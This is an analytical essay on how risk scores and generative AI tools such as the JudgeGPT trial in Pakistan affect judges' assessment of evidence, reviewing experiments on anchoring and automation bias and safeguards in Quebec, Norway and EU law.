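McLaughlin and Spiess's model distinguishes a judge's estimate of risk from the amount of risk the judge will accept. Green and Chen tested whether a risk score changes the weight people give to risk as well as their estimate of it (*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, 2021).

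One experiment had some people estimate risk and others make decisions, because asking for a risk estimate before each decision would have made everyone think about risk, including those not shown a score. Of 2,140 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, 1,040 read profiles of criminal defendants and 1,100 read applications for government home-improvement loans. About a quarter estimated the risk that each of 40 defendants would miss court or be arrested again, or that each of 40 applicants would fail to repay. The rest decided whether to detain each of 30 defendants or whether to refuse each of 30 applicants a loan. Half the participants saw a computer-generated risk percentage, with no advice about what to do.

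For each defendant, the researchers averaged the estimates and treated the result as the risk that the deciders perceived. They did this separately for people with and without scores. They then fitted an equation for each group, where r is perceived risk in tens of percentage points, so that 30% is 3:

log-odds of detention without a score = −2.74 + 0.60r

log-odds of detention with a score = −3.88 + 0.87r

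The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of detention divided by the chance of release. The larger number in front of r means that decisions depended more on risk when participants saw a score. Seeing the score lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% and raised it by 8.7 points for one at 60%. The two equations give the same chance of detention at a perceived risk of about 42%.

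In the loan results, scores apparently made participants less willing to accept any given level of risk, even though the rejection rate barely changed. Scores reduced the average perceived risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, so participants should have approved more loans. But they rejected 22.1% of loans without scores and 23.1% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. At a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of rejection was 8.7% without a score and 18.8% with one.

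People who had seen risk scores do not seem to have noticed that they gave risk more weight. When Green and Chen asked afterwards, they were less likely than people who had not seen scores to support basing decisions on risk. In simulations based on the bail results, the extra weight on risk widened the gap between Black and white detention rates by 1.9 percentage points, because Black defendants had higher perceived risk on average.

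Both results could have another explanation, since nobody measured how risky the participants themselves thought each defendant was. Without a score, participants may have disagreed widely about the same defendant, which would make the average estimate a poor guide to what any one of them believed. A score would bring their estimates closer together, so their decisions would follow the average more closely even if nobody gave risk more weight.

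In the loan experiment, the scores may have taught people that defaults were rarer than they had assumed. Participants estimating risk would then lower their estimates, while someone deciding on loans who wanted to refuse the riskiest fifth of applicants would still refuse the same people. Rejection would look more likely at every level of estimated risk, even though only the estimates had changed. Green and Chen say their data rule out a related explanation, that the scores made participants more confident in their estimates.

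The study is still the most careful attempt to separate the estimate from the decision. But its participants were not judges, and they weighed risk against liberty rather than comparing the testimony of different witnesses.

### When poverty counts for or against a defendant

An experiment with judges suggests that risk information can reverse the effect of a defendant's relative wealth on sentencing. In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) recruited 340 judges with sentencing experience. Each judge read one of four versions of a case and chose probation, jail or prison. The versions differed only in whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the file included a risk assessment.

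The risk assessment made judges less likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poor one. This held after the researchers accounted for the judges' sex, race, politics and jurisdiction.

Skeem and colleagues suggest that a judge may consider a poor defendant less to blame for a crime but also more likely to commit another. On this explanation, a judge who is thinking mainly about blame treats poverty as a reason for a lighter sentence, while a judge who has the same file but is prompted by a risk assessment to think about future crime treats it as a reason for a heavier one.

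As in Dane County, opposite shifts like these could cancel out in the overall figures.

Green and Chen object that the experiment cannot show whether judges gave more weight to risk. The assessment might have raised the judges' estimate of the poor defendant's risk and lowered their estimate of the affluent one's, without changing their priorities. The judges gave only a sentence, so the data fit both explanations.

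The finding also needs to be replicated. The researchers had tentatively expected the defendant's class to have the same effect with or without the risk assessment. With about 85 judges per version, a difference of this kind would have to be roughly 20 percentage points to be clearly distinguishable from chance, so the true effect may be smaller than the one measured.

### The JudgeGPT trial

These experiments used risk scores and short case descriptions. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested a much broader kind of software, JudgeGPT, in working courts in Pakistan. They built it with the country's Federal Judicial Academy. The test involved 1,559 trial judges, about half the national total, who had volunteered for a course on technology and law.

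JudgeGPT is a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge types a question, it searches 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes, adds the ten most relevant passages to the question, and writes an answer with footnotes that link to them. It suggests an outcome only when a judge asks for one.

The researchers assigned the judges at random to three groups:

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Training |
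|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Six lectures on using JudgeGPT in judicial work and checking its answers |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Six lectures on technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | The same general lectures |

Judges with targeted training logged in about 56 times and sent about 212 prompts on average, compared with about 10 logins and 25 prompts for those with general training. Even in the control group, 55% said in a later survey that they often used generative AI, presumably other chatbots.

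The best-known result of the trial is a 6.3% rise in resolved cases. It does not come from comparing the three groups, because Pakistan publishes court statistics by district and the latest available figures ended in 2024. By then only the targeted group had begun training. Mehmood and colleagues therefore used the 487 judges who started in March 2024 and compared districts where they made up a larger or smaller share of the bench. Going from no trained judges to all trained judges corresponded to 9,239 more resolved cases a year. In the median district, the trained share was about 20%:

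0.20 × 9,239 ≈ 1,848 cases, or 6.3% of the average district's 29,201

The data behind this estimate may contain an error. The summary statistics list a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges, although a share cannot exceed 1, and the researchers do not explain the figure. If they used the number of trained judges instead of the share for some districts, the estimate could be badly wrong. A separate analysis based on the number of trained judges also found an increase, but the estimate was less precise.

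If the estimate is right, the trained judges may have spent less time on each case. In an average district, this fifth of the judges would normally resolve about 5,840 cases. If they also resolved all 1,848 extra cases, that was about 32% more than usual, and with no change in working hours, their time per case would have fallen by about a quarter.

We cannot tell from the trial whether the time saved came entirely from research and typing or partly from reading the evidence. Judges reported no significant change in the hours they spent on legal research and judgment writing, or on administration. The reported time measures did not separately cover reading witness statements or hearing testimony.

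### Appeals and better prose

Mehmood and colleagues looked for signs that speed had reduced quality. Districts with more trained judges had slightly fewer appeals. At the median level of exposure, appeals fell by about 0.17 per 1,000 resolved cases, less than 1% of the average of about 19. The fall is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections for testing several outcomes. Higher courts had not yet decided enough appeals for the researchers to study reversals.

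The researchers also collected opinions that judges had submitted for the course, written before and after the training. A language model compared pairs of opinions by the same judge for clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall quality, without being told which came first. It rated the later opinion better about 59% of the time for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. The margin of error on that difference just includes zero. Two Pakistani lawyers who rated 90 of the pairs agreed with the model's choices 70.6% of the time and with each other 73.0% of the time.

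A sharp rise in appeals or a sharp decline in legal reasoning would have been a serious warning, so both measures are useful checks for some kinds of harm. But neither can show whether judges weighed the evidence.

Whether a party appeals depends on many things, including money and the chance of winning. A defendant in the assault trial may accept a conviction because he cannot afford another lawyer, or because the court's confident explanation of why it believed the neighbour convinces him that an appeal is hopeless. If software helps judges write more persuasive reasons, the number of appeals could fall even if judges read less of the file.

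A more basic limitation of comparing the opinions is that the lawyers saw the two judgments but not the case files. They could tell whether an opinion set out its facts clearly, but not whether it left out the report about the broken lamp. An omission might even improve an opinion's score, because a judgment is easier to read without evidence that complicates the account.

### What judges asked JudgeGPT to do

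Mehmood and colleagues used a language model to classify the chat logs by what each judge seemed to want from the software. The table shows averages for 805 judges.

| What the judge wanted | Average share of conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the law | 55% | Precedents for dismissing an application for an injunction |
| Help with a task the judge had already decided | 17% | Simplifying a judgment for the parties |
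| "Substantive AI delegation" | 18% | Whether a man accused of smuggling should get bail |
| Feedback on the judge's own work | 4% | A critical reading of a draft judgment |

*Substantive AI delegation* means the judge asked JudgeGPT to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the opinion, with little guidance beyond the facts. One judge described a dispute between two brothers. The first said the second had taken over their late father's business, and the second said he had founded it himself. The judge asked, "what should be the fate of case?" The answer depends on which brother is telling the truth, and the software had only a few sentences about each brother's claims.

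Delegation varied among judges. For half of them it made up no more than 12.5% of conversations, but at least one judge used the software only to delegate. The researchers conclude that judges did not treat JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That is fair for most of the recorded use, but a fifth of conversations involved delegation, which is substantial for a tool designed to leave decisions with the judge.

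Still, asking for an outcome does not prove that a judge let the software replace their own assessment of the evidence. The judge in the brothers' case may have already heard both men, decided whom to believe, and wanted to see whether the software would raise something new. And a judge who asked only for information about the law may have read only part of the file. The researchers classified the judges' prompts but not JudgeGPT's answers, and did not match the conversations with final decisions, so it is impossible to tell from the logs how often judges adopted what the software suggested.

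Some help with evidence may also be classed as summarisation, which sounds harmless. The researchers included requests to find contradictions in a deposition or evaluate its evidence in that category, which averaged only 4% of conversations. But targeted training presented summarisation as a valuable, low-risk use of JudgeGPT, and judges used it for summaries more often as a result. Summaries of testimony are harder to check than summaries of statutes, and a judge may never learn that one left out a hesitation or inconsistency.

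### How a draft frames a case

Someone who drafts a judgment has to decide which facts to include, what to treat as the main issue and where the doubts lie. In the assault trial, one drafter might begin with the neighbour's identification and then ask whether the brother's testimony is strong enough to cast doubt on it. Another might begin with the darkness and distance and ask whether the neighbour could have recognised anyone. Both drafts could be accurate in every sentence, but the first would encourage the judge to look for weaknesses in the brother's story, and the second in the neighbour's.

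A judge can check each sentence of the first draft against the file and find no mistake. The judge will discover that the draft omits the broken lamp only by reading the pages it does not cite. A polished draft gives the judge little reason to read them, because nothing appears to be missing. If anchors also bring supporting facts to mind, as the disputed theory of selective accessibility holds, the judge may notice even fewer of the facts on the other side.

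Judges have long faced a similar problem with law clerks. Clerks also choose which facts go into a memo, and a clerk who thinks the defendant is guilty may present the case accordingly. But a memo often sets out the arguments on each side before recommending a result, whereas a draft judgment is supposed to sound settled. A judge can also ask the clerk what was left out, and a clerk who attended the hearing may remember that a witness hesitated. A judge can ask a chatbot the same question, but it can answer only from the documents it has.

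The difference is smaller where clerks already write complete judgments, because a judge who signs those with few changes does little independent assessment of the evidence. Software might even help such a judge if it could produce an equally good draft for each side.

The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan does not test how drafts affect judges' reading of the evidence. Its researchers randomised access to the assistant and the training, not the content of drafts, and they did not record which evidence judges read. Judges who asked JudgeGPT for a judgment had to describe the case or paste in documents, so they had usually chosen at least some of the facts themselves. ASSIS, the Rio de Janeiro program, can draft from the case file. When it does, the software makes the first selection of facts, and a reassuring result from Pakistan would not show that this way of drafting is safe.

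### Noticing before deciding

Iris van Domselaar and Isabella Banks, legal scholars at the University of Amsterdam, think the debate about AI in courts has focused too much on judges' freedom to decide. According to Legal Theory Blog's *van Domselaar & Banks on Loss of Judicial Sight* (2026), they argue that judges first have to perceive a case well, by noticing the facts that matter and appreciating their importance, a capacity they call *judicial perception*.

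Suppose the neighbour gave the police three statements, each more certain than the last. An attentive judge may wonder whether her memory improved or whether an officer encouraged her. A program might summarise the statements as "the witness consistently identified the defendant". The judge could still acquit or override any recommendation, but would not learn from the summary that the neighbour had grown more certain, which might have justified either decision.

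Van Domselaar and Banks examine three hypothetical cases with three different AI tools. They consider how such tools could help judges see more, but conclude that the tools are more likely to draw attention away from the details of a case, distort what judges see or strengthen existing biases. They expect that, over time, judges will lose some of their skill at noticing such details and the public will see court procedures as less fair.

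Judges have always relied on evidence that other people have filtered. In an assault case, for example, the police choose which neighbours to interview, an officer turns the answers into a statement, and the lawyers decide which witnesses to call. A software summary could be seen as one more filter, and perhaps a better one, because it might find an inconsistency on page 2,000 of a file that a tired judge would not finish.

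Unfiltered perception is not a realistic standard, as the reply says, but in a contested trial the two sides partly correct for the filtering. The prosecutor has a reason to mention what the defence leaves out, and the defence can ask the neighbour about all three statements. If the software's summary goes only to the judge, after both sides have presented their cases, neither can object to what it omits. The reply is stronger for bail hearings, where the judge may have little more than a police officer's account to begin with.

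Researchers can use hypothetical cases to show how software might impair a judge's perception of the evidence. To measure how often it does, they would need to know what was in each case file and what the judge noticed.

### A study that could settle the question

A trial in Utah has already produced some of the necessary records. *Triage Score* (2026) reports that judges used paper files, without a live hearing, to make the first decision about release. Some judges' files included scores from the Public Safety Assessment and others did not. The researchers obtained the police affidavits and other materials that the judges had read.

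The judges also decided from the same papers whether there was *probable cause*, meaning enough evidence to justify the arrest. A defendant's risk of missing court is irrelevant to whether the police had good grounds to arrest him. If judges found probable cause more often for defendants with high scores, but only when they could see the scores, the scores would have affected their assessment of the evidence. If judges almost always found probable cause, though, their decisions would vary too little to reveal an effect.

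To test suggested outcomes, researchers could run the broken-lamp experiment with a contested assault file. One group of judges would receive the file alone, a second would also receive a draft conviction from software, and a third would receive the same draft with a law clerk's name on it. Half the judges in each group would also receive the lamp report. Those with a draft would be told that it was written before the report arrived, since they might otherwise reasonably assume that it had taken the report into account.

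Before giving a verdict, judges would estimate the chance that the neighbour could have recognised the attacker. These estimates would matter most if nearly everyone convicted, because the report could then make little difference to the verdicts. The researchers would record how long each judge spent on every page. Afterwards, they would ask judges what they remembered, including whether they recalled a fact from the original file that the draft had omitted.

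If about half the judges convicted, the standard error of the difference between two groups' responses to the report would be about 1/√n, where n is the number of judges with each version of the file. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that response from 30 points to 10, the researchers would need:

n = (2.8 / 0.20)² = 196

Six versions would require 1,176 judges. That is a large number, but fewer than joined the JudgeGPT trial.

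Suppose the lamp report lowered the conviction rate by 30 percentage points among judges with no draft, but by only 10 among judges with the software's draft. That would be strong evidence of displacement, especially if judges with the draft also spent less time on the report and gave it less weight in their estimates. If the report's effect was also about 10 points with the clerk's draft, that would suggest the problem lies in receiving a finished judgment, whoever wrote it. But if the report had the same effect in all three groups, judges would still be weighing the new evidence, even if the drafts made them convict more often or finish sooner.

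Judges who know that researchers are watching may read more carefully than they would under a normal workload, so the experiment would be more likely to miss displacement than to falsely detect it. Paper files also could not show how judges assess a witness in person, so a second version would need recorded testimony.

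## Whether rules and design can protect the judge's own assessment

Courts are already adopting safeguards, although nobody has run the broken-lamp experiment to find out how much judges need them. Most safeguards address only some of the reasons a judge might follow a suggestion. For example, a safeguard may address anchoring but not the fear of being questioned by a supervisor.

### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

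If judges record a provisional view before the software shows them anything, its suggestion cannot affect their first reading of the file. Judge Bennett proposed this for federal sentencing in the United States. In a contested trial, the judge would have to write more than "guilty" or "not guilty". The judge in the assault case might write that she thought the neighbour honest but doubted that anyone could recognise a face from across the street at night. The software could then lock her note so that she could not alter it if she later changed her mind.

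In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) report two experiments in which participants judged defendants accused of various crimes, with advice from what they believed was an AI system. Some saw the advice before giving their own judgment and others saw it afterwards. Wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly when it came first. The participants were not judges, but the study is unusually relevant because they decided on guilt rather than the risk of future crime.

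Professionals' decisions can also depend on whether they form a view before seeing an algorithm's advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), by Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Those who had to give a provisional answer before seeing the tool's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with the tool, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Giving a provisional answer did not lengthen the task.

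The radiologists' results suggest that forming a provisional view first protects people from bad advice partly by making them less open to all advice. That may be acceptable at a trial, where software has no special access to what happened. It could be harmful at a bail hearing if the tool predicts better than the judge. In the mid-Atlantic city where about 90% of judges made worse choices than the algorithm, a procedure that made judges stick to their first impressions would probably have increased misconduct by released defendants.

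People may also dislike the procedure. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals to cut carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. The researchers tried making participants answer first, making them wait for the advice, and showing it only on request. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. A judge with 20 cases due might type the first plausible figure, and a court would struggle to tell that figure from a considered one.

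### Arguing against the suggestion

Some judges will see a suggestion early however the software is designed, because a prosecutor has already included it in a sentencing demand. A court could ask them to write down why the suggestion might be wrong, a technique psychologists call *considering the opposite*.

In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston tested whether instructions could reduce bias in how people assess evidence. Students who supported or opposed the death penalty read two studies on whether it deterred murder, one favouring each side. They tended to find the study that agreed with them more convincing. Telling them to weigh the evidence impartially, like a judge or juror, did not help. The bias disappeared when the researchers told them to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. This matters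 for courts because the technique changed how people assessed evidence, not just the number they chose.

Considering the opposite also works on numerical anchors. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, had a customer ask German car experts to value an old car after mentioning a price of 2,800 or 5,000 marks. The experts who heard the higher price valued the car about 1,040 marks higher. When the customer also asked what might be wrong with the price, the difference fell to about 350 marks, reducing the anchoring index from 0.47 to 0.16. The researchers attributed this to selective accessibility, a theory that later replications have undermined, but the technique could work for another reason.

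Asking for too many objections can backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people how a past event could have turned out differently. People who had to list ten thoughts found it hard and became more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable. A form that asks judges for two objections to the suggested outcome may therefore work better than one that asks for ten, though busy judges may copy the same two into every file.

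Software could also show a range instead of one figure. A judge who sees that sentences in comparable cases mostly ran from four to nine months learns how much courts disagree, which a single figure of six months would not show. But a range can also anchor judges. Bennett suspects that the federal guideline range does, and the German students who heard two sentencing demands seem to have followed one or the other instead of averaging them. Nor would a range protect the verdict from anchoring, because any range of sentences presupposes guilt.

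For a verdict, the software could present the best case for each side. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested a similar approach in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). People answered questions about stories they could not read, while two language models argued for different answers and quoted supporting passages. These people were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had no such help. In the assault case, a model arguing for acquittal would probably mention the broken lamp. However, the experiment's questions had known answers in the text, whereas a case file may not show which witness lied. Two confident arguments could also make a weak case look evenly balanced.

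### Explanations, warnings and training

An explanation should help a judge notice when a suggestion depends on something doubtful. The think-aloud study *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* tested counterfactual explanations, which show how a small difference in the facts would change the tool's advice. For example, a judge might learn that the tool would have recommended release if the defendant had had one fewer conviction. If that conviction was for a minor offence, the judge could give the recommendation less weight.

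Eight state judges who already worked with the Public Safety Assessment made a bail decision aloud and then saw the explanations. At first they thought the facts about the defendant had changed. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them because they felt they should judge only the actual defendant. The researchers coached the second group of four judges on how to use the explanations, but these judges reacted the same way.

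The researchers suspect that legal training caused the judges' reaction. Judges often ask whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's act, but the explanations were about the software. Eight judges are too few to rule out that others would use the explanations well, but their reaction was consistent. Earlier studies that the researchers review also found that explanations can make people trust advice more even when it is wrong.

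The best-known written warning comes from *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge had considered a COMPAS risk score, whose formula the manufacturer kept secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but required a warning in every presentence report that contains such a score. The warning must say, among other things, that the formula is secret, that nobody has validated the tool on the state's population, and that some studies question whether it overstates the risk of minority offenders.

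A judge who reads a warning about a score of 8 out of 10 still does not know how far to adjust it. If the score is too high, the right figure might be 7 or 5. In anchoring experiments by Epley and Gilovich (2005), warnings helped people who had thought of the starting number themselves, but not people who had been given it, as judges are when software provides a score.

The court also told judges not to use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Requiring an explanation is stronger than the warning because an appeal court can check that the judge gave one. But a judge who has already anchored on the score can still supply such factors. Loomis's judge said that the sentence would have been the same without the score, and most of the lawyers who threw loaded dice also thought the number they rolled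 had been irrelevant.

Practice with faulty software looks more promising than warnings. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Those who saw the adviser fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. A court could train judges in the same way, using closed cases and software drafts that leave out an important fact. Lectures may affect how judges use the software in other ways. In Pakistan, for example, training led judges to ask JudgeGPT for more summaries.

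### Holding the software to legal doctrine

Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, start from the view that "the human judge in the loop can only do so much", so they try to constrain the software instead. Human judges must justify their decisions in terms of established legal doctrine, and they test whether requiring the same of a language model improves its work.

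The researchers used freedom of assembly cases from the European Court of Human Rights. That court asks whether the right applies, whether the state interfered with it, whether the interference was justified and what follows. In the baseline condition, a model predicted the judgment from only a description of the case. In another, it also received this four-part structure. In four further conditions, it could retrieve guidance in the form of relevant passages from the court's guide, a map of how the legal concepts relate, or both.

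The researchers tested seven models on 13 cases and compared their predictions with the court's outcomes and reasons. Two of the models had finished training before the court decided the cases, so they could not have memorised the judgments. The best models did very well even without guidance, but retrieval brought their predicted outcomes and reasons substantially closer to the court's.

This is evidence that structure can make software less erratic, and perhaps harder for a party to manipulate, but not that judges will scrutinise the software's work. Following doctrine closely may even make a wrong draft more persuasive. The models also worked from a summary of each case and did not have to decide which witness to believe. In the assault trial, a model could apply the law on identification evidence perfectly to a summary that omits the broken lamp.

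### Rules that keep software away from the evidence

Courts can also tell judges not to use AI for the tasks the courts most want to protect. On 31 August 2026, Quebec's chief judges signed common guidelines, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. The guidelines advise against using generative AI to analyse facts, assess evidence or credibility, determine the outcome of a case, or write the reasoning in a judgment. Although they say that AI "must not" be used for several of these tasks, they describe themselves as recommendations, so they have less legal force than that wording suggests.

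Under the guidelines, judges may consider using AI to summarise testimony if the summary is strictly descriptive. Software may report what a witness said, but only the judge may decide what is relevant or credible. In practice the two tasks overlap. A two-page summary of three hours of testimony leaves most of it out, and choosing what to keep involves deciding what is relevant.

The guidelines reduce this risk by requiring judges to check a summary against their notes, the recording or the transcript. They also advise against giving AI tools draft judgments, notes on current cases or legally protected information, and against giving them recordings until the courts have evaluated a tool for that purpose. According to an optional checklist, very little material from a judge's deliberations falls outside the protected categories. A judge who follows all this advice will therefore rarely have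 anything about a live case to enter into the software.

The checklist addresses anchoring most directly. It prompts judges to check whether they formed an analysis before consulting the tool, kept a record of that analysis, and avoided using the output as a starting point for their reasoning. The checklist has no legal force, so judges may ignore it.

Norway is still debating its rules. Draft guidance from the country's court administration would let judges use AI to summarise facts, proofread, check consistency and build templates from earlier cases. The Norwegian bar association objected in October 2026, warning that a well-written and apparently balanced draft can set the premises for the judge's later analysis, even if the judge meant to use it only as a tool (Gräsberg 2026, *Norska advokatsamfundet om AI*). The association would accept AI for language editing once the judge has finished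 the text. Quebec's guidelines are stricter and don't allow AI even to proofread draft judgments.

A ban on judges using AI is hard to enforce because they can open a chatbot on a phone. Before a pilot project in Quebec, 9 of 13 judges surveyed said that they already used AI at least occasionally, though these were volunteers and probably keener on AI than their colleagues. Appeal courts will catch some misuse. Rett24's *Kjennelse opphevet etter KI-mistanke* (2026) reports that Norway's Gulating Court of Appeal set aside a ruling that never mentioned the claimant's argument but included several that nobody had made, and that the lower court was suspected of using AI. The parties will readily notice an invented argument, but a draft that includes every argument and gives one too little weight would be much harder to detect.

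### Automation bias in European law

The European Union's AI Act classes software as high risk if it helps judges research and interpret facts or law, or apply the law to a particular case. Article 14 requires developers to design such software so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and override its output. Under Article 26, a court that uses the software must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

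These duties do not apply yet. An amending law moved their start date for this group of systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and those sections contain both articles.

Awareness may not be enough, because warnings did little to reduce anchoring in the experiments. The Act does not require judges to decide before seeing a suggestion, but Article 6(3) might encourage courts to adopt that order, because it can exempt software that only improves the result of a completed human task. It can also exempt software that detects departures from earlier decisions, provided the software is not meant to replace or influence a finished assessment without proper human review. The developer of an alert for such departures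 might try to rely on this, although the alert is meant to make the judge reconsider. Tools that profile people, such as programs that predict whether an individual will reoffend, do not qualify for the exemption.

Data protection law addresses a different question, whether a human has really decided at all. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a German credit agency had calculated a low score for a woman, and a bank refused her a loan. The agency argued that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always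 led to refusal.

This test requires more than a formal right to reject an output, so it is more demanding than a rule that outputs are never binding, a principle in draft guidelines from the Council of Europe. The recommendations in Dane County were not binding, and they still changed some decisions.

However, *SCHUFA* would be difficult to apply to judges. The court set no percentage, and one cannot be derived from how often judges agree with a tool, because a judge may agree with it without having relied on it. The regulation also does not cover criminal courts' work on offences and sentences, which falls under a separate EU directive with a similar restriction. *SCHUFA* is therefore a useful analogy in criminal cases, but it does not decide them.

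### Defence access, records and freedom to depart

A defence lawyer has a stronger reason than the judge to look for mistakes in the tool's suggestion. With access to the tool, the lawyer could remove an overturned conviction from the input and show that the recommendation changes from jail to release. The counterfactual explanations that the eight judges ignored might be more useful in this form, because the lawyer would be correcting a fact about the real defendant.

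Defence lawyers in Shanghai have no such access. Under Articles 26 and 86 of the AI Act, people in the EU will have the right to know that a high-risk system helped with a decision about them and to have its role explained. The University of Oslo points out that these rights cover only systems on the Act's main list of high-risk uses, which includes judicial tools. An explanation after judgment would help with an appeal but would come too late to influence the hearing.

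Giving lawyers access to the algorithm's output and formula takes time, and developers may resist disclosing their formulas. Access could also anchor the lawyers, as the prosecutor's demand anchored participants playing the defence in the German experiment. A lawyer who sees "nine months" might ask for seven instead of four. Courts could reduce this risk by asking both sides for their submissions before showing anyone the figure.

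A log of the judge's provisional sentence, the software's suggestion, the final sentence and the time of each would let researchers calculate the weight of advice, a direct measure of the software's influence. Over several hundred cases, a court could see whether judges moved as far toward suggestions later found to be wrong as toward sound ones.

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but these need not include the judge's provisional view. Managers could also use logs to control judges by checking who departs from suggestions, as they can in China. A court could keep the logs out of judges' appraisals and let independent researchers study them with the judges' names removed. The defence might still need the record for its own case, which would raise the question of whether a judge's first thoughts should stay confidential.

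Removing penalties for departing from the software's suggestions addresses the pressure to conform, which remains even if judges first form a provisional view. Quebec's checklist includes whether the judge can reject any suggestion without giving a reason. Judges must still justify the decision itself, but they have no extra form to complete when they depart from the software. Alternatively, a court could require the same short explanation for accepting a suggestion as for rejecting it.

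No study has tested whether either approach makes judges more independent. Both could make sentencing less consistent, and the first would leave a court with less information about why judges disagree with the software. Neither would protect a judge from newspapers or voters who blame her for releasing someone against the software's advice.

### The time that careful review takes

Courts buy this software largely to save time, which most of these safeguards use up. Suppose a contested case takes three hours: 90 minutes to read the evidence, 20 to decide and 70 to write the judgment. A draft reduces the writing to 25 minutes of editing, saving 45. If the judge spends 10 minutes recording a provisional view and 20 checking the draft against the file, the saving shrinks:

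net saving = writing time saved − provisional view − checking = 45 − 10 − 20 = 15 minutes

That is about 8% of the original three hours. A judge who skipped the provisional view and read only the pages cited in the draft would spend 30 minutes reading instead of 90, and would save 85 minutes in total, even after the same 20 minutes of checking. In this example, most of the time the software could save comes from reading less of the evidence.

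Quebec's guidelines warn that the need to check AI output can cancel apparent gains in efficiency. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports that 22 volunteer judges used nine AI assistants in a pilot from December 2025 to March 2026, mainly for editing and translation. The court set the assistants to refuse requests for draft judgments, legal interpretation or help with a decision. Every session opened with a reminder to verify the output.

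After two months, 13 of the 17 judges who answered a survey reported moderate or significant time savings. In the final survey, 9 of 19 respondents agreed that the output needed significant verification before use, and 4 disagreed. Some of the 4 may have used the assistants only for simple tasks, but the court had told all users to verify all output. In a separate test, the assistant that corrects legal citations invented an author's first name. Users still gave it one of the highest satisfaction ratings, and the court suggests they may not notice such rare errors.

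The pilot had no control group, and the court did not measure how thoroughly judges checked the output. Even so, limiting software to translation and editing seems a sensible way to save time, since errors in a translated paragraph are easier to find than omissions from a summary of a trial. In the pilot's rules, the court called the AI's response "a starting point, not a final result", but a few months later it published a checklist warning judges not to start their reasoning from the response.

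### Why public trust is a poor check

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the public may not object to superficial review, so public pressure may not give courts a reason to spend the extra time. In two experiments, 7,651 participants assessed sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human or an algorithm. In a hybrid version, a human looked at the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say.

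People thought the algorithm's decisions were less fair than the human's. A hybrid procedure, in which a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, eliminated this difference, even when the review was minimal. The difference disappeared completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

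Norwegians are sceptical about AI in sentencing, according to Rett24's *Befolkningen er skeptisk til KI i straffeutmålingen* (2026). That scepticism need not conflict with the experiments, because people may distrust AI in general but feel reassured when told that a judge makes the final decision. A court could therefore cut its review of each draft from two hours to two minutes without losing much public confidence.

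A court would have to test its judges to find out whether they review drafts properly. It could include closed cases in their training and leave one important fact out of each draft. If the judges noticed 60 of 100 omissions, the court could estimate that they miss about 40%, give or take ten percentage points. They would probably miss more in live cases, where nobody has told them to expect a test.
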